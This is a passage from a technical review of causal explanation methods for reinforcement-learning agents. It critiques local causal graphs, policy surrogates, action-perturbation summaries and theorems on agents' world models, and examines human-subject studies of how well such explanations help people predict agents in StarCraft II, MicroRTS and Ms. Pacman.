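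Dependencies appeared and disappeared as the state changed. In FingerSpin, a robot finger spins an object by striking it. While the two are in contact, many variables affect one another, but once the object spins freely, many of the entries become zero. In BallInCup, a string connects a ball to a cup, and the variables are more independent when the string is slack than when it is taut or the ball is in the cup. In CheetahRun, the pattern follows the robot's gait.

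Most entries stay zero or non-zero for several steps in a row, then switch when something makes or breaks contact. In ReacherHard, the entries never switch. The pattern of switching may also depend on the agents. The CheetahRun and WalkerRun agents averaged about 352 and 328 points out of a possible 1,000, and better runners would touch the ground differently.

Pandaram and colleagues then trained ordinary neural networks to predict the next state, to test whether they would learn this structure from prediction alone. The networks' derivatives had far fewer zeros than the true ones, even with a looser threshold of 10⁻⁶ for counting a derivative as zero. Adding the true derivatives to the training objective increased the number of zeros, but it remained orders of magnitude too low. A general penalty on the derivatives also increased the number of zeros but made the predictions worse.

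Supplying the true derivatives hardly changed prediction accuracy, so one-step accuracy gives little indication of whether a network has learned the right dependencies. This is a serious problem for Study E's importance ratings, which come from the derivatives of a similar network. However, counting zeros is a harsh test for a network with smooth functions, since a spurious derivative of 0.0001 would count as a failure without affecting any explanation.

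### Graphs that change with the state

For the robot tasks, a single fixed graph would need nearly every arrow, making causal chains hard to read. One response is to use different graphs in different states. In the vacuum world, the arrow from position to clean1′ could then disappear once cell 1 is clean. The influence weights of Yu and colleagues do not allow this.

*Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) uses vector quantization, which sorts inputs into a limited number of groups. A network turns the current state and action into a vector and matches it to the nearest entry in a learned list. Each entry has its own graph, and the model predicts the next state using that graph. For the vacuum, one entry could cover sucking in cell 1 when it is dirty, and another the remaining cases. The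 approach suits environments with a few distinct regimes, such as contact and no contact. If the list has too few entries, situations that need different graphs have to share one.

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) has no such list. A penalty during training makes its attention sparse by removing any connection between objects that does not improve the predictions enough. The connections depend on the current state, so two balls can be connected when they collide and unconnected at other times. *Dynamic Sparsity* suggests choosing the strength of such a penalty by aiming for the average sparsity of the true dynamics. This works only where a simulator can supply the derivatives.

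Lei, Schölkopf and Posner report that *SPARTAN* learns accurate local graphs, adapts to changed dynamics from a few examples, and is robust when irrelevant objects disappear. A causal structure ought to help in these conditions, because a change to one mechanism should leave the others unchanged. Ghosh's results suggest caution in crediting the graph for such gains, since a model without one can do just as well when it learns from equally varied data. Nam and colleagues describe the attention patterns in their model, which also change with the state, only as a soft structure of predictive influence.

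A local graph can also omit an arrow that is necessary for an explanation. When the robot finger is a few centimetres from the object, a tiny movement of the finger has no immediate effect on the object. The derivative is zero, so a graph of the current state has no arrow between them. Yet the movement may be useful because it brings the finger into contact with the object a few steps later. Explaining the movement requires simulating far enough ahead to include the contact, and the model's errors must stay small until then.

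## Whether a model of the environment explains the policy

A model that represents the environment perfectly can still give the wrong reason for an agent's action. Madumal and colleagues raised this objection to their own first model in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writing that that model's structural equations represent the environment and not the policy. Its explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it.

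The causal chain from an action to a reward can often help explain how the agent came to have its policy, because training makes an action more likely when reward follows it. But an agent may keep choosing the action in situations where the chain no longer applies, or may have learned it by accident. The environment's equations are the same in every case, so they cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

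### Replacing the policy

One way to test the objection is to keep the environment, replace the policy, and see which parts of an explanation change. Suppose three vacuums are each in cell 1, which is clean, while cell 2 is dirty, and each goes Right.

- The careless vacuum crosses whenever its own cell is clean.
- The careful vacuum crosses only if the other cell is dirty.
- The random vacuum picks one of the three actions by chance.

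An action influence model (AIM) with the correct graph gives the same causal chain for all three vacuums, from the action Right to the new position to the dirt in cell 2. But only the careful vacuum went Right because of that dirt, and the random one did so for no reason.

| Part of an explanation | Does it change with the policy? |
|---|---|
| the arrows and current values in an AIM's answer | no |
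| the simulated effect of a single action | no, if the equations are correct |
| the simulated effects over several steps | yes, because the policy chooses the later actions |
| the values in a reward decomposition | yes, because they assume that the agent goes on following its policy |
| the predicted distal action | yes, because the network learns it from the agent's own sequences |
| the conditions in a tree that imitates the policy | yes |

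The simulated chains of Yu and colleagues only partly pass this test. For the random vacuum, the later steps of the chain would differ and might never reach the dirt. But the program sets the first action itself, so the simulation doesn't show why the agent chose it.

Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection for strategy games. The arrow from a player's attacking units to the enemy's base always appears when those units destroy the base, because they can only attack. A viewer who sees the attack learns little from the arrow and nothing about the player's strategy.

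In practice, the policy also affects the fitted equations through the data. For example, Madumal and colleagues' equation for supply depots reflects how many depots the agent usually has with a given number of workers. An agent that built in a different order would give a different equation under the same game rules. This dependence on the policy is a fault in a model of the environment, but it may help the model predict what the agent will do.

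### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues test their equations by task prediction, on the reasoning that a model too inaccurate to predict the agent's next action would be of no use to a person either. The environment's equations do not mention the agent's choice, so the test needs an extra rule to get from one to the other. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the current state into every fitted equation. Each equation belongs to one action and predicts the next value of one variable.
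2. Calculate the absolute difference between each prediction and the variable's current value.
3. Find the equation with the largest difference and predict its action.

They justify the rule by saying that the agent will try to follow the optimal policy and will therefore take the action with the biggest impact. They call this an approximation, but it is a guess about the agent, because the rule uses no rewards and ignores whether a change is good or bad. An action that lost the agent ten units would count as much as one that gained it ten.

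The rule's accuracy also depends on the units of measurement, even when the environment and the policy stay the same. In the vacuum world with the true equations and the careless policy, leaving "blocked" aside, crossing always changes the position by 1, while sucking up dirt changes a cell's cleanliness by 0.9 on average. The algorithm therefore always predicts that the vacuum will cross, which is right in only four of the eight states. If the position is instead recorded in metres, with the cells half a metre apart, crossing changes it by 0.5. The algorithm then predicts Suck in a dirty cell and a move in a clean one, which is right in all eight states.

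Madumal and colleagues report accuracies of 94.7 per cent in StarCraft II, up to 86.0 in CartPole, up to 72.1 in LunarLander and about 57 in BipedalWalker. They conclude that the models perform reasonably well, and best where the causal structure is clear. They do not compare the models with a program that always predicts the agent's most common action. If the StarCraft II agent took one of its four actions on 90 per cent of steps, that program would be 90 per cent accurate, and the equations would have removed only about half of its errors. If the most common action made up 40 per cent of steps, which the table of results also allows, they would have removed about nine-tenths.

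In CartPole the baseline is easier to guess, because an agent that keeps the cart near the centre has to push left and right about equally often. Always predicting the same push should therefore score about 50 per cent, so a score of 86 per cent means that the equations and the rule together carry information about the agent. The score doesn't show where that information comes from. The equations may describe the cart well and the rule may happen to suit this agent, or the equations may have picked up the agent's habits from its data.

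### A tree that imitates the policy

*Distal Explanations* addresses this problem by adding a surrogate policy, a simple model that imitates the agent's choices. A program records the agent's states and actions during training and fits a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. The tree can have no more leaves than there are actions, which keeps explanations short. When someone asks about an action, the program follows the tree from its root to a leaf and collects the variables tested along the way.

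| Environment | Actions | Best structural equations | Small tree | Unrestricted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small tree predicts the agent's action better than the equations do in all six environments, as expected of a model fitted to the agent's actions. In LunarLander, however, the gain is surprisingly small, at less than one percentage point. Removing the limit on the tree's size hardly helps, so the limit doesn't explain the small gain. It is possibly small because the training data come from an agent that was still learning. The tree would then imitate a mixture of earlier policies and random exploration, but it is tested on the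 finished policy. This table has no majority-action baseline either.

A decision tree limited to one leaf per action cannot represent some simple policies. The careless vacuum's policy needs four leaves, because the vacuum sucks in cell 1 if cell 1 is dirty and in cell 2 if cell 2 is dirty. With three leaves, one per action, the best possible tree chooses the correct action in six of the eight states.

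The tree may also test variables that have nothing to do with what the action achieves. *Distal Explanations* therefore keeps only those variables that also lie on the action's causal chain, and adds the rewards at the end of the chain. In its example, the agent builds a supply depot, and the tree has tested the number of units (4) and the number of barracks (1). The chain runs from depots through units to enemy losses, so the explanation keeps the units and drops the barracks. (The accompanying text names the barracks as the shared variable, but the printed explanation uses the units.)

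This filter makes the explanation tidier by removing evidence about the policy. According to the tree, the number of barracks helped determine the agent's choice. A new depot does not affect the barracks, but that is a fact about the environment and has no bearing on whether the agent took the barracks into account. In the vacuum example, a good tree for the careless policy tests the position and clean1 before it predicts Right. The causal chain for Right runs through the position and clean2, so the filter would drop clean1, even though clean1 is what made the vacuum leave.

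Even without the filter, a tree can predict every recorded action and still use the wrong variables. Suppose each episode ends as soon as both cells are clean. Whenever the vacuum is in a clean cell 1, cell 2 must then be dirty, so the careless and careful vacuums produce identical records. A tree that tests only clean1 and a tree that also tests clean2 would both predict those records with 100 per cent accuracy. To find out which tree matches the vacuum's policy, someone has to put the vacuum in a state missing from the records, with both cells clean, and see what it does.

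### A graph fitted to the policy's behaviour

Zhang and colleagues avoid separating the environment from the policy by fitting one graph to the trained agent's trajectories. In their tests of behaviour prediction, the action is a variable in the graph like any other, and its parents are supposed to be the variables the agent responds to. They claim only that the graph is faithful to the policy's behaviour, not that it recovers the network's internal reasoning.

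To test this, they ran trained agents for 200 episodes in each of four environments. For a given state, a local version of the graph shows which variables affect the action and how strongly. For each of these variables, they fit a separate model, made of many small regression trees, that predicts the action. The final prediction is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by how strongly each variable affects the action.

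| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

A plain decision tree does better in CartPole, and the causal method does better in the other three environments, with the biggest lead in the strategy game. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of faithfulness, but their method differs from the baseline both in using a causal graph and in combining many trees instead of using one. Combinations of trees usually predict better than single trees, with or without a graph. The fair baseline would be the same kind of combination with all the state variables as inputs.

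The graph also does not restrict the predictions to information from the action's parents, because each model receives one parent together with variables that are not causes of the action in the graph. One of Zhang and colleagues' two criteria for a faithful model is that the parents alone contain enough information to predict the action. If the extra variables help, the accuracy does not show that this criterion is met.

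The test set is also a difficulty because it contains only cases in which the local graph gives the action at least one parent. The method has no explanation of the action in the other cases, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many there were. If they made up 30 per cent of the MicroRTS-Lite data, an accuracy of 86 per cent on the rest would mean the method was right for only about 60 per cent of the agent's decisions.

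Replacing the policy would change this graph, as it should. But a reader cannot tell whether a particular arrow comes from the game's rules or the player's policy, which matters when they use the graph to answer "what if" questions. In one MicroRTS position, the local model has an arrow with a strength of −0.88 from the blue side's ranged units to the red side's heavy units. Zhang and colleagues read this as a promising strategy for blue, and in the following steps a ranged unit does destroy a heavy one. They also simulated making more blue heavy units, and saw one of these destroy a red heavy unit. Both outcomes follow from the rules of combat. But the arrows showing that blue's heavy and ranged units suppress each other probably come from the player's production choices, so giving blue an extra heavy unit for free need not reduce its ranged units.

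### Disturbing the actions

Changing an agent's actions shows more directly than recording them which actions affect the outcome and which are only habits. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ask why a trained policy succeeds or fails. They add a small random shift to each action the policy chooses, then carry out the shifted action. The policy reacts to the resulting state, so the effect of a shift on the total reward includes the policy's corrections.

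A whole episode contains hundreds of states and actions, each of which is a variable in a large structural causal model. Kekić and colleagues compress it into a model with two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y, connected by

Y = αZ + noise.

They learn two functions. One calculates Z from all the states and actions of an episode, and the other turns the shifts into a single change to Z. The small model cannot change Y directly, so it has to explain every effect of the shifts through Z.

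The functions should satisfy interventional consistency, which means that the small model responds to a change in the same way as the full one. Suppose an episode has two actions that do not affect each other, and the total reward Y is 2A₁ − A₂ plus noise. A good summary is Z = 2A₁ − A₂. If the first action is shifted by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, Z calculated from the shifted episodes is 0.8 higher on average. Converting the shifts into a change to Z, 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and applying it to the small model gives the same distribution for Z and Y. If the summary were A₁ alone, a shift in A₂ would change the reward in the real episodes, but the small model would predict no change. Training minimizes the average difference between the two results over many random shifts.

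Several summaries might fit equally well, which would make any one of them a poor explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary is unique, apart from its scale and zero point, under these conditions:

- each variable is a function of its causes plus noise;
- the noise in the rewards is independent of the other noise, whose distribution meets a technical condition;
- Z has some effect on Y;
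- the two routes agree for every possible shift of every state and action variable.

The method found the known solution in ten artificial models. The proof does not directly cover the reinforcement-learning experiments, because those shift only the actions and the agreement is only approximate. Kekić and colleagues restrict Z to a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each time, so that they can draw it as a heat map. The map shows which values, at which times, go with a higher or lower reward.

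The method's first test was a pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance. One policy earned more reward when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions were evenly spread, so the difference must come from the policy. A model of the environment could not have revealed this difference, because a correct model would be symmetrical too.

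For another policy, the map for the shifts showed that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially late in the episode. The recorded episodes confirmed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full turn to get it upright again.

The second task was a simulation of a table tennis robot arm with four joints moved by artificial muscles. Rewards were high when the robot swung its arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. The map also suggested that the robot had more trouble with balls that flew towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. Kekić and colleagues compared this with the positions of 400 missed balls. More of them had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than on the inner, as the map implied.

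These results depend on the policy as well as the environment, so they pass the replacement test. But they explain the policy's score, not its choices. The pendulum's map shows that the policy does worse in one direction, but not what in the network or its training caused this. Some of the early swings in table tennis may also be due to the random shifts. Those swings would show that mistiming a swing lowers the score, but not that the policy tends to do it.

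### Measuring what the action depends on

In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) include the policy in the causal graph. The graph has three kinds of arrow: those between state variables within a step, those from the state to the action, and those for the transition to the next state. A person supplies the arrows within and between states, and every state variable gets an arrow to the action. The method fits the equations, including the one for the action, by regression on the agent's trajectories.

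To measure how much state variable i matters to the action a, they change its value by a small amount δ, let the change spread through the graph with the noise held fixed, and calculate

importance of i = |new action − a| / δ.

One of their examples separates a good idea from the agent's reason very clearly. A policy decides how much to water a crop. The crop grows fastest when 0.4 × humidity + 0.6 × irrigation equals the square of the radiation, so the best amount does not depend on the crop's weight. The policy in the example is

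irrigation = (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) × (1.6 × crop weight + 0.2) / 0.6.

Wang and colleagues included the factor with the crop weight as a deliberate mistake. With humidity at 0.12, radiation at 0.70 and crop weight at 0.44, the policy gives 0.67 units of water when 0.74 would be best. According to Wang and colleagues, an AIM would produce the explanation that the agent waters the crop to increase its weight and thereby the final yield. That explanation would fit the best policy equally well. The importance measure does distinguish the two policies, because by the formula above, crop weight has an importance of about 1.2 for this policy and would have none for the best one.

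The measure still reflects the environment as well as the policy, because changing one variable can affect the action through another. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has to stop at the end of a road. The policy accelerates, then brakes once the remaining distance falls to a fixed value. The state also includes the distance already travelled, which the policy doesn't use. Both distances have the same peak importance, 0.502. A saliency map, computed by changing one input while holding the others fixed, gives the travelled distance an importance of zero.

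Wang and colleagues prefer their own result because moving the car forward shortens the remaining distance. They also object, reasonably, that changing one distance alone would describe an impossible road, and a network's response to an impossible input may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. But zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know which inputs the policy uses, while 0.502 is relevant to someone who wants to know what in the world would change the agent's action if it were different.

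When an agent has only a few possible actions, a small change in the state often doesn't change its choice. In blackjack, changing the player's total by one point rarely changes the decision to draw or stop, so the importance of the total is zero at most steps. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the measure, based on the change in expected return. This version is more useful in blackjack, but it can assign importance to variables that don't affect the agent's choice. For example, pests reduce the harvest whatever the agent does, so they affect the expected return without affecting the irrigation. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based version by default.

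They also measure importance over time by joining copies of the graph, one for each step, and tracing how a change at an early step affects a later action. In blackjack, an earlier action matters more the closer it is to the later decision. An extra point in the player's total matters about equally whenever it occurs, because it carries over to the final total. A saliency map cannot show these delayed effects because it covers only one step. Even a question about the policy requires the environment's equations here, because they determine how the earlier change affects the state in which the agent decides.

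However, the equation for the action imitates the policy, as a decision tree does, and can be wrong in the same ways. Researchers who have the policy's network can use it instead of this equation and keep the fitted equations for the other variables.

### Training the policy inside the model

Yu and colleagues try to close the gap by training the Build-Marine agent on the same model later used to explain it. This approach has some merit. For example, if the model lacked an arrow from workers to money throughout training, an explanation that leaves out the extra income correctly describes the simulated part of that training.

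The causal model is only loosely connected to the policy, which is a separate network that picks actions without using the model. The policy may ignore variables on a causal chain or rely on variables outside it. The model also changes during training. A behavior that the policy learned in an early round may come from an arrow that is no longer in the final graph, but the explanation uses only the final graph.

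The LunarLander example with continuous throttles lacks this connection, because Yu and colleagues trained the policy before they fitted the model. The explanation is as separate from the policy as any in Madumal and colleagues' first paper.

The connection would be much closer if the agent used the model when choosing an action. Suppose the vacuum simulated each of its three actions, added up the predicted rewards, and took the action with the highest total. Its choice would then depend on those predictions, even where they were false. An explanation that cited them would be faithful to the policy by construction, and one could check directly whether a prediction had mattered by changing it.

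### What a capable agent must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) presents a theoretical argument that a good enough agent contains a model of its environment even if nobody gave it one. For each of a large family of changes to the environment's variables, the agent has a policy that earns nearly as much as the best one. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments of the kind they study, somebody who knew all these policies could work out an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the reward. If the policies were optimal, the model would be exact.

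The proof requires that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise one fixed action would be best in every state. It also requires that the agent's action does not affect the reward through other variables. A forecaster who bets on the weather meets this second condition, but the vacuum doesn't, because its moves affect the reward through its position. Most of the agents in the literature on causal explanation don't meet it either.

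Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, drop that restriction. Their agent receives a goal along with the state, and must achieve every goal in a large class, including long sequences of steps, nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They show how to extract transition probabilities from such an agent by offering it choices. Suppose it can aim for either at most k successes in ten attempts to suck up dirt or more than k, and must indicate its choice by its first action. If suction works nine times out of ten, the chance of more than eight successes is 74 per cent, and the chance of more than nine is 35 per cent. A good agent therefore aims for "more than k" when k is 8 and "at most k" when k is 9. An observer can infer from this switch that about nine attempts in ten succeed. Making the goals four times as long roughly halves the upper bound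 on the estimate's error.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes them fully, and that every state is reachable from every other. The vacuum world as described so far doesn't meet the last condition, because a clean cell never becomes dirty again. The result also doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which can do well without such a model.

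Nearly all the methods for causal explanation have been tried on agents that learned one task in one environment, and neither theorem covers such agents. The careless vacuum behaves the same way whether its motor works 60 or 90 per cent of the time, so nobody could recover the motor's reliability from its policy. Where the theorems do apply, they show only that the agent's behaviour across many goals or changes contains information about the environment, not that a particular choice depended on a particular part of that information.

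For very general agents, a model extracted from the agent's own choices may explain those choices better than one fitted to the environment. A researcher could then compare the extracted model with the environment. If the extracted model put the motor's reliability at 60 per cent and the true figure were 90, an explanation of the agent's choices would have to use 60, and even a perfect model of the environment would give the wrong number.

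## Whether people can read and use the explanations

An explanation can describe the environment and the policy correctly and still be useless to its reader, because it is too long to follow or because shortening it removed the part that mattered. A more accurate model tends to have more arrows, which make its explanations longer. Only a few studies have tested what people learn from these explanations.

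### Fewer arrows, worse predictions

Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about this conflict in terms of η, the threshold that decides how many arrows the independence tests keep. Their main text is inconsistent about the effect of η, linking a smaller η first to a sparser graph and then, two sentences later, to a denser one. In the appendix proof, the parents found with a smaller threshold are always a subset of those found with a larger one, so the first statement is correct and a smaller η gives fewer arrows.

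Let D measure how far a predicted distribution is from the true one, with D = 0 for a perfect match. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If η₁ ≤ η₂, the theorem states that

average D with the parents from η₁ ≥ average D with the parents from η₂.

The proof assumes the equations are trained well enough to return the exact probabilities of a variable given whatever parents they have. The difference between the two sides is then the information the added parents give about the variable beyond what the kept parents give. This can't be negative, so extra parents never make the predictions worse on average.

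In their proof, Yu and colleagues assume that a false parent carries no information, but it can if a true parent is missing. For example, when the analyst in the vacuum world forgot to record position, dirt in cell 2 helped predict whether cell 1 would become clean. The theorem still holds, because a false parent that carries information can only improve the prediction.

In the vacuum world, suppose a strict threshold removes the arrow from position to clean1′. The graph becomes easier to read, and if all combinations of state and action are equally common, the loss is only about 0.13 bits per prediction. But the model now gives Suck a 45 per cent chance of cleaning a dirty cell 1 wherever the vacuum is, and a reader can no longer learn from its explanations that the vacuum moved in order to reach the dirt.

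In the theorem, a model counts as more readable if it has fewer arrows, but Yu and colleagues did not test this on people. The theorem also assumes that the equations are fitted with unlimited data. With few records, extra inputs can make a fitted equation less accurate, so a model with fewer arrows may sometimes be both easier to read and more accurate.

### How quickly a chain grows

A causal chain has a copy of every variable for each time step. With n state variables and H steps, it can have up to n²H arrows. This maximum is 144 for the Build-Marine example, which has six variables and four steps, and 40,000 for 100 variables over four steps.

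The number of paths grows even faster. If every variable has three parents, a variable four steps ahead has 3⁴ = 81 paths leading back to the starting state, and one ten steps ahead has 59,049. A diagram can show each shared arrow once, but a reader tracing how an action leads to a reward has to follow the paths. Each additional type of reward adds its own set of paths, and LunarLander has at least six types.

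Researchers have several ways of keeping chains short, and each can hide something.

| Way to shorten the chain | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| use fewer variables | six out of hundreds in Build-Marine | anything not on the list, such as where new barracks go |
| accept fewer arrows | the 95 per cent interval for MicroRTS instead of 90 | real effects with weaker evidence, such as barracks producing heavy units |
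| drop low influence weights | Yu and colleagues' threshold τ | an influence that many parents share |
| select some rewards | two types in LunarLander | trade-offs with the others, such as the risk of crashing |
| simulate fewer steps | four in both of Yu and colleagues' examples | effects that come later |
| keep only the ends of the chain | the minimally complete explanation | how the action leads to the goal |

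The last of these is the least harmful. The program still has the whole chain and can show the middle steps to anyone who asks, but it can't show a variable that was never in the model.

People may also want more detail than these methods give. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, showed 82 participants pairs of explanations and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. Participants preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers point out that the best action was usually obvious in their simple example, so an explanation of one action may have seemed trivial. The study also measured preference, and people can prefer a long explanation without learning more from it.

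### The 120-person study

Researchers in explainable AI rarely test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7 per cent. Suh, Smith and colleagues used search terms to narrow down the papers, so they may have missed some studies, but probably not enough to make human studies common. Yu and colleagues' paper also has no human study.

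The largest test of explanations from a structural causal model is still the one by Madumal and colleagues. They recruited 120 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and divided them evenly among four groups:

- **No explanation:** only the video of the game, with a description of the scene.
- **Relevant variables:** statements that an action is likely to increase a certain variable, with a graph of states and actions.
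- **Causal:** answers from the action influence model, with the relevant part of its graph.
- **Detailed causal:** the same, with a graph that also includes the agent's smaller individual actions.

Participants first learned to recognize the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft II agent. Those in the explanation groups could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, as often as they liked. Finally, everyone watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four of the predictions involved a causal chain participants had already seen, with different values, and the other four required them to combine chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

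| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| no explanation | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The last column comes from a second analysis in which "I don't know" earned no points. The means hardly changed, so participants almost never chose that answer. This matters because someone who always chose it would have scored 8 in the first analysis, only half a point less than the group without explanations.

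The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). (The paper's text swaps these two values, but its table has them in the right order.) It scored 2.4 points higher than the group with no explanation, which equals 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight (95 per cent interval about 0.3 to 2.1). Adding detail to the causal explanations brought no visible benefit. The group with detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.097), though it did not do significantly worse than the group with simpler causal explanations either.

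The comparison with relevant variables is fairer because both groups had text and a graph to study. The advantage in that comparison was about one prediction in eight, and the interval barely excludes zero.

This is decent evidence that the explanations helped people predict the agent, but weak evidence about learned causal models. Madumal and colleagues drew the graph themselves, and their answers to "why" questions don't use the fitted equations. Participants may therefore have benefited mainly from an expert's knowledge of StarCraft II, and a short guide to the game's rules, which no group received, might have helped as much.

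Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding. A person who learns how the game works and assumes that the agent plays sensibly can predict a competent agent's actions without knowing anything about its policy. With the careless vacuum, someone who knows only that moving Right leads to dirt in cell 2 will predict correctly until both cells are clean. Testing people on an agent with a strange habit would show whether they had learned about the agent or only about its environment.

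### Naming the action that comes next

The same group's next study, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, began with explanations that people wrote themselves. Thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents and received no explanation, a state-action explanation or a causal one. In each of eight rounds, they then predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation of its behaviour, producing 240 explanations in total. The researchers labelled the ideas in each explanation and found that people referred most often to the agent's actions and to features of the game, followed by future actions, such as building barracks so that the agent can train soldiers.

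This third place is the main reason for adding the later, "distal" action to an explanation. But the participants wrote their texts on the same page where they had just predicted what the agent would do next, and that task may well have made them think more about the future.

The group then tested distal explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the adversarial scenario, the agent fights an enemy base. In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control part of the map and have to build a series of structures together. Every participant saw all three scenarios and all three types of explanation, in different combinations, with 30 people for each combination. They answered four questions per scenario, choosing from three actions and "I don't know".

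| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(One row of the paper's results gives 50 per cent for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but the reported test statistics fit 53.)

The first two columns come closest to replicating the 120-person study, but they support it only weakly. Causal explanations scored higher in every scenario, but the difference was significant only in the adversarial one (p = 0.019), and only in a test that treats each person's four answers as independent. Comparing people's total scores instead gives p = 0.056. With 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. No independent group seems to have repeated either experiment.

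Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one, where the gap was 31 percentage points. The researchers say that finding out why needs further work. One likely reason is that only the collaborative scenario asked participants what they themselves would do next to help the agent. A distal explanation names an action that the current one makes possible, and in a task with a fixed building sequence this may come close to giving the answer. That is useful in a teammate, but the gap doesn't show that people understood the agent better.

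### Eight experts and a feedback loop

Zhang and colleagues tested a graph that an algorithm had learned, but with far fewer people. Eight graduate students with more than seven years' experience of strategy games watched a MicroRTS game, wrote down the causal links they saw and compared these with the global graph, which summarizes all the recorded games. They also answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, with and without a local causal model of the current position. Without the causal model, they could consult earlier positions and SHAP values, a standard measure of how much each input contributes to a model's output.

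The experts got eight out of eight questions right with the causal model and four out of eight without it. If each expert answered one question in each condition, as these totals suggest, four were right only with the model and the other four were right both times. If the model made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four experts who were right only once were right in the same condition. Zhang and colleagues say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons and call its results exploratory.

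The questions are a bigger problem than the sample size. One of the two printed examples is which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Somebody with the graph can find the answer by following an arrow from enemy heavy units. A correct answer therefore shows that experts can read the graph, but it is evidence that the graph describes the agent correctly only to the extent that the recorded outcome agrees with the graph.

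One expert at first couldn't make sense of the local graph's negative arrows in both directions between the blue side's heavy and ranged units. After the experimenter explained the loop, the expert accepted it as "a tradeoff rather than a contradiction". Zhang and colleagues conclude that users may need guidance in reading the graphs.

However, the same two arrows drop out of the global graph at the 99 per cent interval, so the evidence for them is relatively weak. The expert learned to interpret the loop but had no way to check it, and someone with the experimenter's authority could probably have made a false arrow sound just as reasonable.

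### Satisfaction and trust

Participants in all three studies also rated the explanations on five-point scales. In the 120-person study, they rated causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. The difference for understanding was only 0.4 points and not significant. Participants rated causal explanations significantly higher than no explanation only for sufficient detail. In the distal study, the ratings followed a similar pattern to the prediction scores. About 40 per cent of ratings for distal explanations in the collaborative scenario were the highest possible, compared with about 20 per cent for causal ones. There was no significant difference in the rescue scenario.

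In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts rated the explanation quality of the local causal models between 4.4 and 4.6. The global graph scored lower, at 3.75, on whether it gave sufficient information, partly because it doesn't show how strong each causal link is. Nobody rated the SHAP values on the same scales, so these scores have no baseline.

Ratings of this kind are poor evidence that an explanation works. *ACTER* (2024) presents a method for finding changes to an agent's past actions that would have prevented a failure. In its user study, one group of participants saw car crashes along with the action to change and what to do instead. Another group saw only which action to change. Participants rated the fuller explanations as significantly more useful, more detailed and easier to act on. But when they had to find the mistake in new crashes without help, the two groups were right in 42.6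 and 42.2 per cent of cases.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found the same gap on a larger scale in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred participants had to work out an agent's goal from an explanation. None of the four types of explanation used a structural causal model.

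| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| description of the next action | 28.7% |
| image highlighting what influences the next action | 22.5% |
| guessing | 25% |

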